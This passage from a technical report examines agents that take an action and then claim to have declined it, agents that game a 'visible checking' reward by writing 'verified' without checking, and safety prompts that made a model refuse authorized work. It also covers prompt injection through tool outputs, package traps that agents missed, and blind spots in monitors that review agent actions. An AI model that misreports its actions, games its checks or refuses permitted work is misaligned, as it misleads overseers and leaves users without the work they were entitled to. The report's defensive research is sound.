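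The verifier marks an analogy without a similarity score as verified as long as the calculation ran, even if the two cases are nothing alike. A citation includes a digest of its source, and the verifier must reject the claim if the source has changed since. A new advertisement on a supplier's web page could cause a rejection, so the collecting agent should save the page and cite the copy. Kadaboina checked 38,563 possible states of the record-keeping process and found no broken rules, but that doesn't show whether the format reduces false claims by agents.

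*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) focuses on the moment when an agent declares its work finished. In evidence-carrying termination, the company first writes a contract listing the claims the agent must support, the evidence it may use and the calculations it may perform. The harness records the tool calls in a ledger. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each claim to ledger entries and names a calculation. A program checks that every required claim is present, that the cited calls succeeded and covered the right items and dates, and that the calculation gives the stated value. If any check fails, the agent gets the reason and must continue.

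In Liu's main live test, agents began 66 runs with incomplete evidence. When certificates were required, none of these runs stopped too early, compared with 40 under an existing control program. A language model that read the full record let 18 stop too early and held back 21 of 66 runs that were ready to finish. With certificates, agents completed 97 of 132 runs with proper support, compared with 92 under the control program. Certificates added about a quarter of a cent and 2.3 seconds per run.

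The tasks were artificial, and the checks specifically target most of the planted faults. Liu also left out of the main results two tasks that challenged the system's assumptions about trust. The zero therefore shows that the checks work on the faults they were built for, but it doesn't rule out that an agent with a certificate sometimes stops too early.

### "312 duplicates removed"

Suppose the cleaning agent receives 10,000 price records and reports "312 duplicates removed". Under evidence-carrying termination, its certificate might contain this claim:

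```
claim:        duplicates removed = 312
evidence:     receipt 1 (file received: 10,000 records, digest A)
              receipt 2 (file saved: 9,688 records, digest B)
calculation:  records in receipt 1 - records in receipt 2
```

The harness counts the records and writes both receipts, so the cleaning agent can't invent the numbers. The program subtracts 9,688 from 10,000, gets 312 and accepts the agent's claim that it removed 312 records. If the agent had never saved a new file, there would be no second receipt, and if it had removed 290 records, the subtraction would give 290 instead of 312.

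But the certificate proves only that 312 records were removed. The subtraction would still give 312 if the cleaning agent had compared product names but not suppliers, and deleted one company's hinge because another company sells the same hinge.

A better contract defines a duplicate as a second record with the same product and supplier. It requires every product-supplier pair in the original file to appear exactly once in the new one. The new file would fail this test because the hinge was deleted. The contract should also specify which record to keep when duplicates have different prices, and require the remaining records to match the originals apart from the date format.

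The 312 duplicates are also worth reporting upstream, because the collecting agent stated in its manifest that no pair appeared twice. Even if the cleaning was perfect, the original file did not match its manifest.

### Genuine receipts for false results

None of these checks guarantees that a tool's answer is true. A receipt, like the price file's manifest, can accurately record an outdated price, and the certificate will accept any total calculated from that price. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims with the highest trust rating were wrong, mainly because of errors in the tool's own data.

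In *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, Bondar (2026) proposes that data sources sign their own answers. The signature would cover the question, the answer, the time, the agent's identity and a random number that stops anyone from reusing an old answer. Certificate authorities would vet each source, and a layer between the agent and its tools would block any answer without a valid signature. The proposal has four levels, from no records to signed answers with a protected log of every call.

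Unlike a harness's own receipts, this would reveal changes made between the source and the harness. It would certify who supplied an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. It would also require the sources to cooperate, and few suppliers are likely to sign their price pages for a customer's agent. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, and it expired on 2 September 2026.

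Bondar also describes how an agent can vouch for its own guess. The agent writes the guess into a database, later queries the database, and gets the guess back with a valid signature. The proposal's strictest level prevents this by denying agents write access, ignoring anything the same agent wrote, or requiring an institutional review before the data becomes available.

Two outside sources can share errors. If two price databases are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given price only 0.25% of the time. If both copy from the same feed, they can be wrong together 5% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. An invoice is a better second source for a website price because it comes from a sale.

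A result that matches what was declared can still contain planted instructions, as can a tool's description. If an attacker hides an instruction in a product description, the tool returns exactly what is on the page, so the digest, signature and receipt are all valid. Zhang and colleagues note that security researchers therefore advise treating tool outputs as untrusted. The harness can reduce the risk by passing on only the fields the next agent needs. Instructions can still get through in a product name, but not in a price field that accepts only numbers.

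## Where to put the check and what to do when it fails

A pipeline can run its comparisons in three places. The model can decide to make them itself, fixed code in the harness can make them every time, or a separate agent can examine the artifact or the first agent's work. Each place suits different questions about an artifact:

| | The model's own judgement | Fixed code in the harness | A separate verifying agent |
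|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the same bytes? | Only if it runs a digest program | Yes | No better than the code |
| Who vouches for them? | It may notice an odd name or address | Yes, if someone has recorded the expected signer | It can research an unfamiliar signer |
| Do the contents fit the description? | Sometimes | Yes, for counts, fields and versions | Often, including descriptions in ordinary prose |
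| Are they true or safe? | Sometimes, from its own knowledge | Only against a list, such as known vulnerabilities | Sometimes, if it can find outside evidence |
| Cost | Little extra | Usually under a second, plus the work of writing rules | At least one more model call |
| Typical failure | It doesn't look, or it looks and carries on | It passes anything the rules don't cover | It makes the same mistake as the first agent |

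### The same model in two harnesses

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, measured how well agents protect themselves while installing software. They wrote twelve scenarios, each with a trap in a Python project's own files, and had agents set up the projects. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models, counting Cursor's automatic model choice as one model. The prompt didn't mention security, and a run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the trap before installing the package.

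The table combines all nine configurations. The untrusted registry appears twice because Bagmar and Saraf tried it at two kinds of address.

| Trap | Caught |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Misspelling in the project's manifest | 270 of 270 (100%) |
| Two files that give different package names | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 (100%) |
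| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Extra registry offering a poisoned "newer" version of a public package | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| 377 misspelled names in one file | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Settings file that redirects the installer | 30 of 90 (33%) |
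| Registry address hidden in the requirements file | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Untrusted registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 (0%) |

Agents were much better at noticing bad names than bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas extra registries are routine in company projects. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was the exception and caught every source trap in every run. Before refusing the registry on the same computer, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that would collect passwords and keys. A model can sometimes judge whether an artifact is safe, which no digest comparison can do. But even Opus installed all the vulnerable versions, and in 28 of 30 runs it named the vulnerability only afterward.

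Bagmar and Saraf also gave the same model the same project in two harnesses:

| Model and trap | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, registry on the same computer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry at a public address | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, redirected settings file | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

They credit Opus's better result in Claude Code to that harness's pause before each command, and Sonnet's better result in Copilot to a system prompt that stresses security. These explanations are plausible, but switching harnesses changes many things at once, and Shan found that an approval step made no difference. The Opus comparison is also weaker because an agent can reasonably take a registry on the same computer for a developer's own mirror. Bagmar and Saraf left this trap out of their prompt tests for that reason. The comparison does show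 that a company has to test the particular model and harness it uses, and test them again when either changes.

### Security prompts and a pre-install check

In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a sentence in the prompt helped only with the danger it mentioned. This is evidence against a possibility that Shan's trials left open, that one more sentence would solve most of the problem.

More specific instructions helped three OpenAI models in Codex catch the hidden registry. The catch rate was 0% with no instruction, 33% with a general request to be careful about security, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with a rule that named the installer option used in the trap. The same models had caught this trap in 9 of 30 uninstructed runs in the main experiment, so the real gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest. None of these instructions stopped a model from installing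 a vulnerable version, but an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's catch rate for one such package from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

Asking for a security review after installation is too late. In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package in all ten runs and identified it in all ten when the user then requested a quick security review, but the package's code had already run.

Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install check is about 400 lines of Python that plug into Claude Code. When the agent issues a command for pip, Python's standard installer, the check examines the command before the computer runs it. It looks for seven things:

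- a name one small change away from a popular package's name
- a name that doesn't exist on PyPI
- a package first published less than 30 days ago
- a registry outside a short trusted list
- a registry or vulnerable version hidden in a requirements file
- a setting that redirects the installer
- a version with a known vulnerability that a later version fixes

If anything matches, the check blocks the command and reports the reason to the agent. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios it was tested on. It missed the one in which an error message recommends an unrelated package, because that package is real and has an ordinary name. The check and the model complement each other, since every agent had refused that package but none had refused a vulnerable version, which the check finds by searching a public database.

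The name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%), including tomli, which is one letter away from toml. The rate would probably be higher in practice, because this test left out the vulnerability check and many real projects use registries other than PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that more than 10,000 requirements files contain the address of a registry run by PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The check would flag all of them until the company added that registry to its trusted list.

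The check was also designed around these scenarios, so its result of ten out of eleven doesn't predict how it would handle a new trick. The check reads only pip-style commands, but an agent can install packages in other ways. The published outline also accepts any address that contains a trusted name, so a registry at pypi.org.example.com would pass. A production version should compare the whole domain. It should also compare digests and signers, which the current version doesn't do, as in the eight-step procedure for pricetable.

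### Verifiers that an agent can't overrule

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, set out four conditions for a verifier:

1. The verdict comes from a different component than the one that produced the work.
2. The verdict is binding. A controller program enforces it, so the agent can't treat it as advice.
3. Each verifier checks one level of the specification: the original request, the plan or a single step. A rejection then shows where the fault arose.
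4. Retries are limited. When they run out, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

In the price-report pipeline, one verifier would compare the cleaned file with the cleaning agent's instructions, a second would check whether the agents' outputs fit together as planned, and a third would compare the finished report with the company's request. If the cleaned file follows the instructions but doesn't suit the reporting program, the plan is wrong, and rerunning the cleaning agent won't help.

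Afoud and Wu divide each verifier into a gate, which is fixed code, and an optional judge, which is a model. The gate runs first because it uses almost no resources, and the judge receives only what the gate has passed.

A test of part of this design used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and five questions that each required four linked facts. Two versions without verification gave no answers in 20 runs because they kept calling tools until they hit a limit. A version with gates answered four of the five questions correctly and declined the fifth. It ran each question twice with identical results, for a total of eight correct answers in ten runs.

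Gates produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot, and judges produced one. But the versions with gates also had loop controls, including one that stopped the agent from repeating a call. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless loops. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether verifiers catch wrong answers that look right.

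Adding a planner reduced the score to one in ten. In one failed run, every completed step passed because its answer was of the right type and appeared in the retrieved text. But one early answer was wrong, and the later steps built on it. The pilot had no verifier for how the steps fit together, a gap the third condition is meant to close.

The judge did catch an agent submitting a placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu then found that three lines of code could catch the same fault. They suggest running a judge during development and adding a gate for each fault it repeatedly finds.

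### Verifiers that share the agent's mistakes

Afoud and Wu attribute their judges' weak performance to the judges using the same model as the agent. A verifier is least useful when it is wrong in the same cases as the agent it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Using a verifier and an agent from different developers therefore gives a company less independence than it might expect.

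A model also tends to be lenient toward its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and reports that each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after adjusting for the model's general leniency. Adding more verifiers may not help much. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, models with similar tendencies made similar errors, so combining them added little independent evidence.

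The quality of the second model matters as well as its origin. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), six setups that used a different model as reviewer found between 35% and 58% of factual errors. Better agents are also harder to check. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger models make fewer of these errors.

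A verifier built on the same model as the original agent can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the verifier has a narrower task and can look up evidence about one disputed claim. That evidence probably matters more than which company trained the model. A verifier that only rereads a price report may accept an outdated price just as the first agent did, but it has a good chance of finding the error if it opens the supplier's latest invoice.

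An agent can also mislead its verifier with persuasive explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that approves or blocks actions. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so neither those explanations nor text from a malicious web page can persuade it. But it also can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, for example, the model can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a database or invented it. OpenAI's Codex similarly uses a separate agent to review requests to act outside a restricted environment.

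What an agent receives still needs checking even when another model reviews its actions. Anthropic's reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. By default, it also allows the agent to install any package listed in the project's manifest, and some of Bagmar and Saraf's traps were in that manifest.

### Whether agents stop when they should

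Finding a mismatch does little good if the agent carries on with the task anyway. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other is nearly identical but contains a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and either refuses or asks a question in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

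The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Newer models have come out since, but progress has been uneven. Recent Claude and Gemini models stopped more reliably than their predecessors, while recent GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

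Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document, but the document's year is 2024 in the file's metadata and 2025 in the official register. An agent that writes the briefing anyway has ignored the kind of mismatch a checkpoint is meant to catch.

When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool result. Models were no more likely to stop when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. These results are a good reason to have the harness enforce a failed check instead of just reporting it to the model.

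An instruction to be careful can have the opposite problem. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested agents on 120 scenarios where they should pause and 24 where the user had authorized the action. They compared a standard prompt, a prompt with safety instructions, and runtime checks that ran before each tool call. Results for three of the seven models show how much the effect of a prompt varies:

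| Model | Setup | Hazardous actions stopped | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard prompt | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Safety instructions | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Runtime checks | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Standard prompt | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Safety instructions | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Runtime checks | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard prompt | 61.7% | 29.2% |
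| Claude Opus 4.6 | Safety instructions | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Runtime checks | 90.0% | 79.2% |

With safety instructions, GPT-4o kept asking for permission that the user had already given. The runtime checks did better on both measures for every model. But blocking actions alone can't make an agent complete more tasks, so some of the improvement probably came from differences in the prompts. The scenarios also covered the same three kinds of problem that the checks look for.

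### Choosing a response

A checkpoint that finds a mismatch has six main options:

- Block the next step.
- Quarantine the artifact, which means storing it where people can examine it but agents can't use it.
- Fetch the artifact again.
- Ask the sender to explain or correct the difference.
- Escalate to a person.
- Continue with a visible warning.

The choice should depend on whether the company can undo the next step and on which check failed:

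| What failed | The next step is reversible | The next step is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Fetch again once, then quarantine | Fetch again once, then quarantine |
| Signature or signer | Quarantine and escalate | Quarantine and escalate |
| Count, fields or other contents | Ask the sender, and continue with a warning if the rest is usable | Block until the sender corrects it |
| Truth or safety | Continue with a warning while looking for more evidence | Block and escalate |

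Digest and signature failures get the same response in both columns because these checks rarely raise false alarms, and a failure may mean that the whole file came from someone else. A false alarm can occur when another program rewrites a data file without changing the data, but a canonical digest can prevent this. Installing or running a package always counts as irreversible.

The harness should use a list the company wrote in advance to identify irreversible actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend setting such rules by policy because a model can misjudge how sensitive an action is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by reversibility and by how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then deny the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest.

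Fetching again fixes an interrupted download, but the checkpoint should try only once or twice, because more retries may hide a persistent fault. A question to the sender should state the exact mismatch, such as "The manifest lists 10,000 records and the file has 9,400", so that the collecting agent has something specific to fix. If the signer is wrong, the company should contact the sender using details it had before the artifact arrived.

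Blocking one command may not be enough, because agents look for another route after someone denies a request (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). If the harness stops pip from installing a package, the agent may download the same file another way. The harness should therefore block the file by its digest, and block the registry if the source is the problem.

Agents may also fail to pass on warnings. npm's installer prints a warning after it installs a vulnerable package. In 20 such installations, Opus 4.8 told the user about the warning every time, but GPT-5.5 did so only once. If the pipeline continues with 600 price records missing, code should note the gap in the manifest and the finished report rather than rely on each agent to mention it.

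### Reviewers who stop looking

Escalating to a person works only if that person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's reviewing model caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

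Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and programmers whose own work is at risk may do better. But the decline over a session fits earlier research, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarizes as showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

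Since most flags may be false alarms, the checkpoint should escalate to a reviewer only those that neither code nor the sender can resolve, and should combine flags with the same cause. It should show the reviewer what the sender declared, what arrived, and what will happen if the reviewer approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can undo the action.

### Mismatches that someone causes on purpose

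A strict checkpoint gives an attacker a way to stop the pipeline. Someone who can't forge a valid price file may still be able to change one byte of it every week, so the digest never matches and the report never appears. False alarms can also wear down reviewers until the company turns the check off.

Limits on retries create a similar opening for attackers. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the run is unattended, it ends instead, according to Anthropic's earlier description. This stops a compromised agent from trying forever, but anyone who could provoke three blocks in a row could end an overnight job. Anthropic doesn't report any such attack.

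The company can reduce the damage by stopping only the work that depends on the suspect artifact. If one supplier's records fail the check, the report can still cover the other five suppliers and state which one is missing. If a new version of pricetable fails, the coding agent can stay on 2.4.1. A second download route for the price file would force the attacker to tamper with both routes.

Falling back to an old version is also risky, because an attacker might want to keep the company on a version with a known flaw. The harness should give each fallback an expiry date and alert a person when that date passes. It should also count failures by sender and by route. If the same file fails every week from one mirror but arrives intact from another, the company should investigate the first mirror rather than loosen the check.

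## Training agents to check

Fixed code in the harness can run the comparisons someone has written rules for. For everything else, such as a search result whose contents nobody declared in advance, a pipeline relies largely on the model's judgement. Developers could try to improve that judgement through training. Results so far are discouraging, but the experiments left out much of what such training would need.

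### When a tool returns a wrong answer

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested how readily 14 models accept what tools return. The models answered 418 factual questions using a web search tool and solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes. They also summarized papers and novels using a sub-agent, a second model that reads a document and reports back.

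The researchers then made the tools return false content, which was plausible in the main condition. Search results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one. The sub-agent's summaries each contained one false claim. The code executor multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

Yang and colleagues define the adoption rate as the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs in which a tool returned it. The override rate is the same share for questions the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

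| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of overreliance, because agents use tools to find out things they don't know. Even a high override rate can be partly reasonable, since an agent can't tell whether its memory of a frequently changing fact is still right, and current search results are normally a better guide. But agents also override their memory of facts that don't change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after searching.

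Agents also adopted less plausible errors. When the search results gave the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it in 12.6% of runs. They adopted 24.5% of arithmetic results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101. In the main condition, they adopted results with the wrong sign less often (14.7%) than results with the right sign (56.3%).

Larger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false answers, with override rates between 33% and 40%. On tasks that required both a search and a calculation, average accuracy across six models fell from 98% to 20% when both tools were wrong.

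The highest adoption rate, 94.7%, came from questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could read, so the agents had little chance of noticing a false report. An agent that can check the source itself may be harder to mislead. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, wrong tool results overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the cases.

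### Noticing the error and repeating it

Agents often had doubts about a result and used it anyway. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In runs where these models adopted a wrong arithmetic result, they mentioned a conflict in their final reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. The conflict rates probably overstate how often the models doubted the number itself, because complaints about rounding and formatting also counted.

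Users rarely heard about these doubts. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers containing false content came with a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and excluding that model, the figure is 1.5%.

Nearly every model ran the code executor more often when the executor's results were wrong, which also suggests suspicion. But repeating the calculation could not help, because the tool multiplied the result by the same factor every time. A test with a known answer would have exposed the fault at once. For example, if the factor is 1.3, a program that adds 2 and 2 prints 5.2.

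Agents could not run such a test in the search task, because the researchers rewrote the relevant results of every query. An agent that searched again found the same false answer and could compare it only with its own memory.

In arithmetic tasks, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The comparison isn't clean, since the prompt told agents that had the tool to use it. Still, these models can clearly do the arithmetic and reject a wrong number, but they lack the tendency to do so when the number comes from a tool.

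### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models: to compare the tool's result with what the agent already knew ("Compare"), to make one different follow-up request if the two conflicted ("Verify"), and to describe any conflicting evidence to the user ("Disclose"). The first number in each cell is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is how often the agent adopted the tool's result when it was wrong.

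| Tool | No instruction | Verify | Compare | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The paper recommends "verify" because, on average across models, it lowered adoption for all three tools without making agents less accurate when the tools were right. The effect varied widely between models, though. With the code executor, "verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma-4-31B's at about 20%.

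The "Compare" instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results from 90.7% to 71.5%, probably because the model searched less. Using a tool less helps an agent avoid the tool's errors, but the agent also loses correct answers. When the search results were false, they reached the model in 49% of runs with the instruction, compared with 90% without it.

Labels on the search results had less effect than the instructions. Without labels, the average adoption rate was 75.4%. When the prompt told agents to consider the source of each result, the rate was 72.4% for results labeled Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X. Numerical reliability scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 gave rates of 71.5%, 71.8% and 73.7%. The labels "low" and "high" gave 70.3% and 74.9%.

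Agents adopted 70% of the false answers even when those answers were labeled unreliable, perhaps partly because the agents had no other source. When the prompt didn't include an instruction to consider the labels, no label had a measurable effect on average, so a company that adds reliability labels to its tools should also instruct its agents to consider those labels.

### What further training changed

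Yang and colleagues also trained three models with downloadable weights on search tasks, using four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate 194 successful runs in which the search results were correct.
- SFT with recovery added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses to the same false result and taught the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
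- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write four answers to each prompt and rewarded the correct ones. Half of its 904 prompts contained only correct results.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when results are correct, followed by the change in how often agents adopt false results. A good method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

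| Model (accuracy / adoption before training) | SFT | SFT with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (92.8% / 83.1%) | −1.2 / −1.2 | −2.2 / −4.5 | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (94.5% / 68.8%) | −11.0 / +12.1 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −0.7 / −1.4 | +0.2 / +2.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B (95.5% / 67.2%) | −7.2 / −6.1 | −3.6 / +4.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and two of those reductions are too small to distinguish from chance. A fifth method, on-policy distillation, trains a model on a teacher model's assessment of its answers. It made Gemma-4-12B worse on both measures. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, depending on the training mix, and adoption rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%.

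The small scale of the training helps explain these results. Most methods used a few hundred examples, and the four main methods adjusted only a small set of added weights. The SFT examples all came from Qwen, which may be why imitating them hurt the other two models' accuracy much more than Qwen's.

GRPO has a further difficulty because it learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If a model resists a false search result 10% of the time, all four answers in a group will be wrong in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), and GRPO can't learn which answer to prefer when all are equally wrong. If the search results are correct and the model is right 95% of the time, all four answers will be right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴), which is just as uninformative.

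The lack of anything to check was probably a bigger obstacle. During GRPO training, the model had to answer from a fixed set of search results and couldn't search again or open another source. In a quarter of the prompts with false content, four of the five results were correct, so the model could compare them. In the rest, it could answer correctly only by trusting its memory. An honest reply such as "I can't confirm this" earned nothing, because the reward went only to correct answers.

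At best, such training teaches an agent to trust its memory more, which would be harmful in an agent that reports last week's prices. The results therefore don't rule out that training would work if agents could check something and were rewarded for checking it well. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scale they tested. They also trained only on search, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about training agents to compare a file with its manifest.

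### Using what the model already registers

Part of the problem may be that models don't act on information they have. Yang and colleagues examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, in runs where the agent had accepted the code executor's result. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell almost perfectly whether the result was correct. This might mean the model detects the error, but the classifier could also have relied on superficial signs, such as unusual digits in the altered numbers.

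They then tried activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it is writing. They calculated the average difference between activations after wrong and correct results, then added some of that difference to make the model react as if the result were wrong. With mild steering, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with wrong results rose from 23% to 29%. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, with adoption falling from 46% to 42% and accuracy rising from 28% to 29%. Gemma-4-31B's adoption fell from 28% to 25%, but its accuracy also fell, from 17% to 7%.

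Strong steering cut Qwen's adoption rate to 3%, but it also cut the share of problems the model solved with a working tool from 100% to 10%. A low adoption rate can therefore mean that an agent has become useless, so any test of training or steering has to include correct tool results.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) takes a related approach to mathematics problems. A monitor pauses the model when a tool result is due and calculates a confidence score from the model's output layer. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor inserts an instruction to accept the result and answer. If the score is lower, the model gets no such instruction but can still use the result.

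Training can also improve how well an agent knows its own reliability. An agent is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy and calibration together. The trained agents were better calibrated, and the improvement carried over from a local training environment to noisy web searches and to mathematics. These results are more encouraging than those of Yang and colleagues, but they concern a different skill. An agent that is only 55% sure of a price has good reason to check it, but it still has to learn to do so.

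### Designing the reward

Training an agent to check would require tasks where checking is possible and sometimes worthwhile. In the price-report pipeline, the developer could give the cleaning agent thousands of files and plant mismatches in some of them, such as missing records, a wrong signer or outdated prices. The agent would have tools to count records, compute digests and look up invoices.

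Some files should differ from their declarations in harmless ways, such as in the order of their fields, so that the agent also learns what to accept. Others should come with no evidence either way, and the agent should report that it can't verify them.

The reward matters as much as the tasks. Suppose that 10% of files have a harmful mismatch. A real check catches 90% of these, wrongly flags 1% of sound files and costs the agent 0.05 points. The developer could reward the agent in three ways:

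- For visible checking, the agent gets 1 point whenever its written output mentions a check.
- For detection only, it gets 1 point for each mismatched file it rejects.
- For correct outcomes, it gets 1 point for accepting a sound file or rejecting a mismatched one. It loses 1 point for rejecting a sound file and 5 for accepting a mismatched one.

This table shows the average points per file:

| What the agent does | Visible checking | Detection only | Correct outcomes |
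|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every file | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Writes "verified" and accepts every file | **1.00** | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rejects every file | 0 | **0.10** | −0.80 |
| Runs a check and acts on the result | 0.95 | 0.04 | **0.87** |

If the developer rewards visible checking, the agent does best by writing "verified" without checking anything. Looking for a command in the log wouldn't fully solve this, because an agent can compute a digest and ignore it. If the developer rewards only detection, rejecting everything catches every mismatch and costs nothing. Only the third reward makes a real check the best choice. Its 0.87 points come from

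0.9 × (0.99 − 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5) − 0.05

The first term covers sound files, the second covers mismatched ones, and the last is the price of the check.

The training program should score these outcomes from logs the agent can't edit, using what the agent did with each file, not what it wrote about it. The scores can still be wrong if a supposedly sound file contains an error that nobody planted. The program would then penalize an agent for correctly flagging the error, so a person should review a sample of the apparent false alarms before the developer trains on them.

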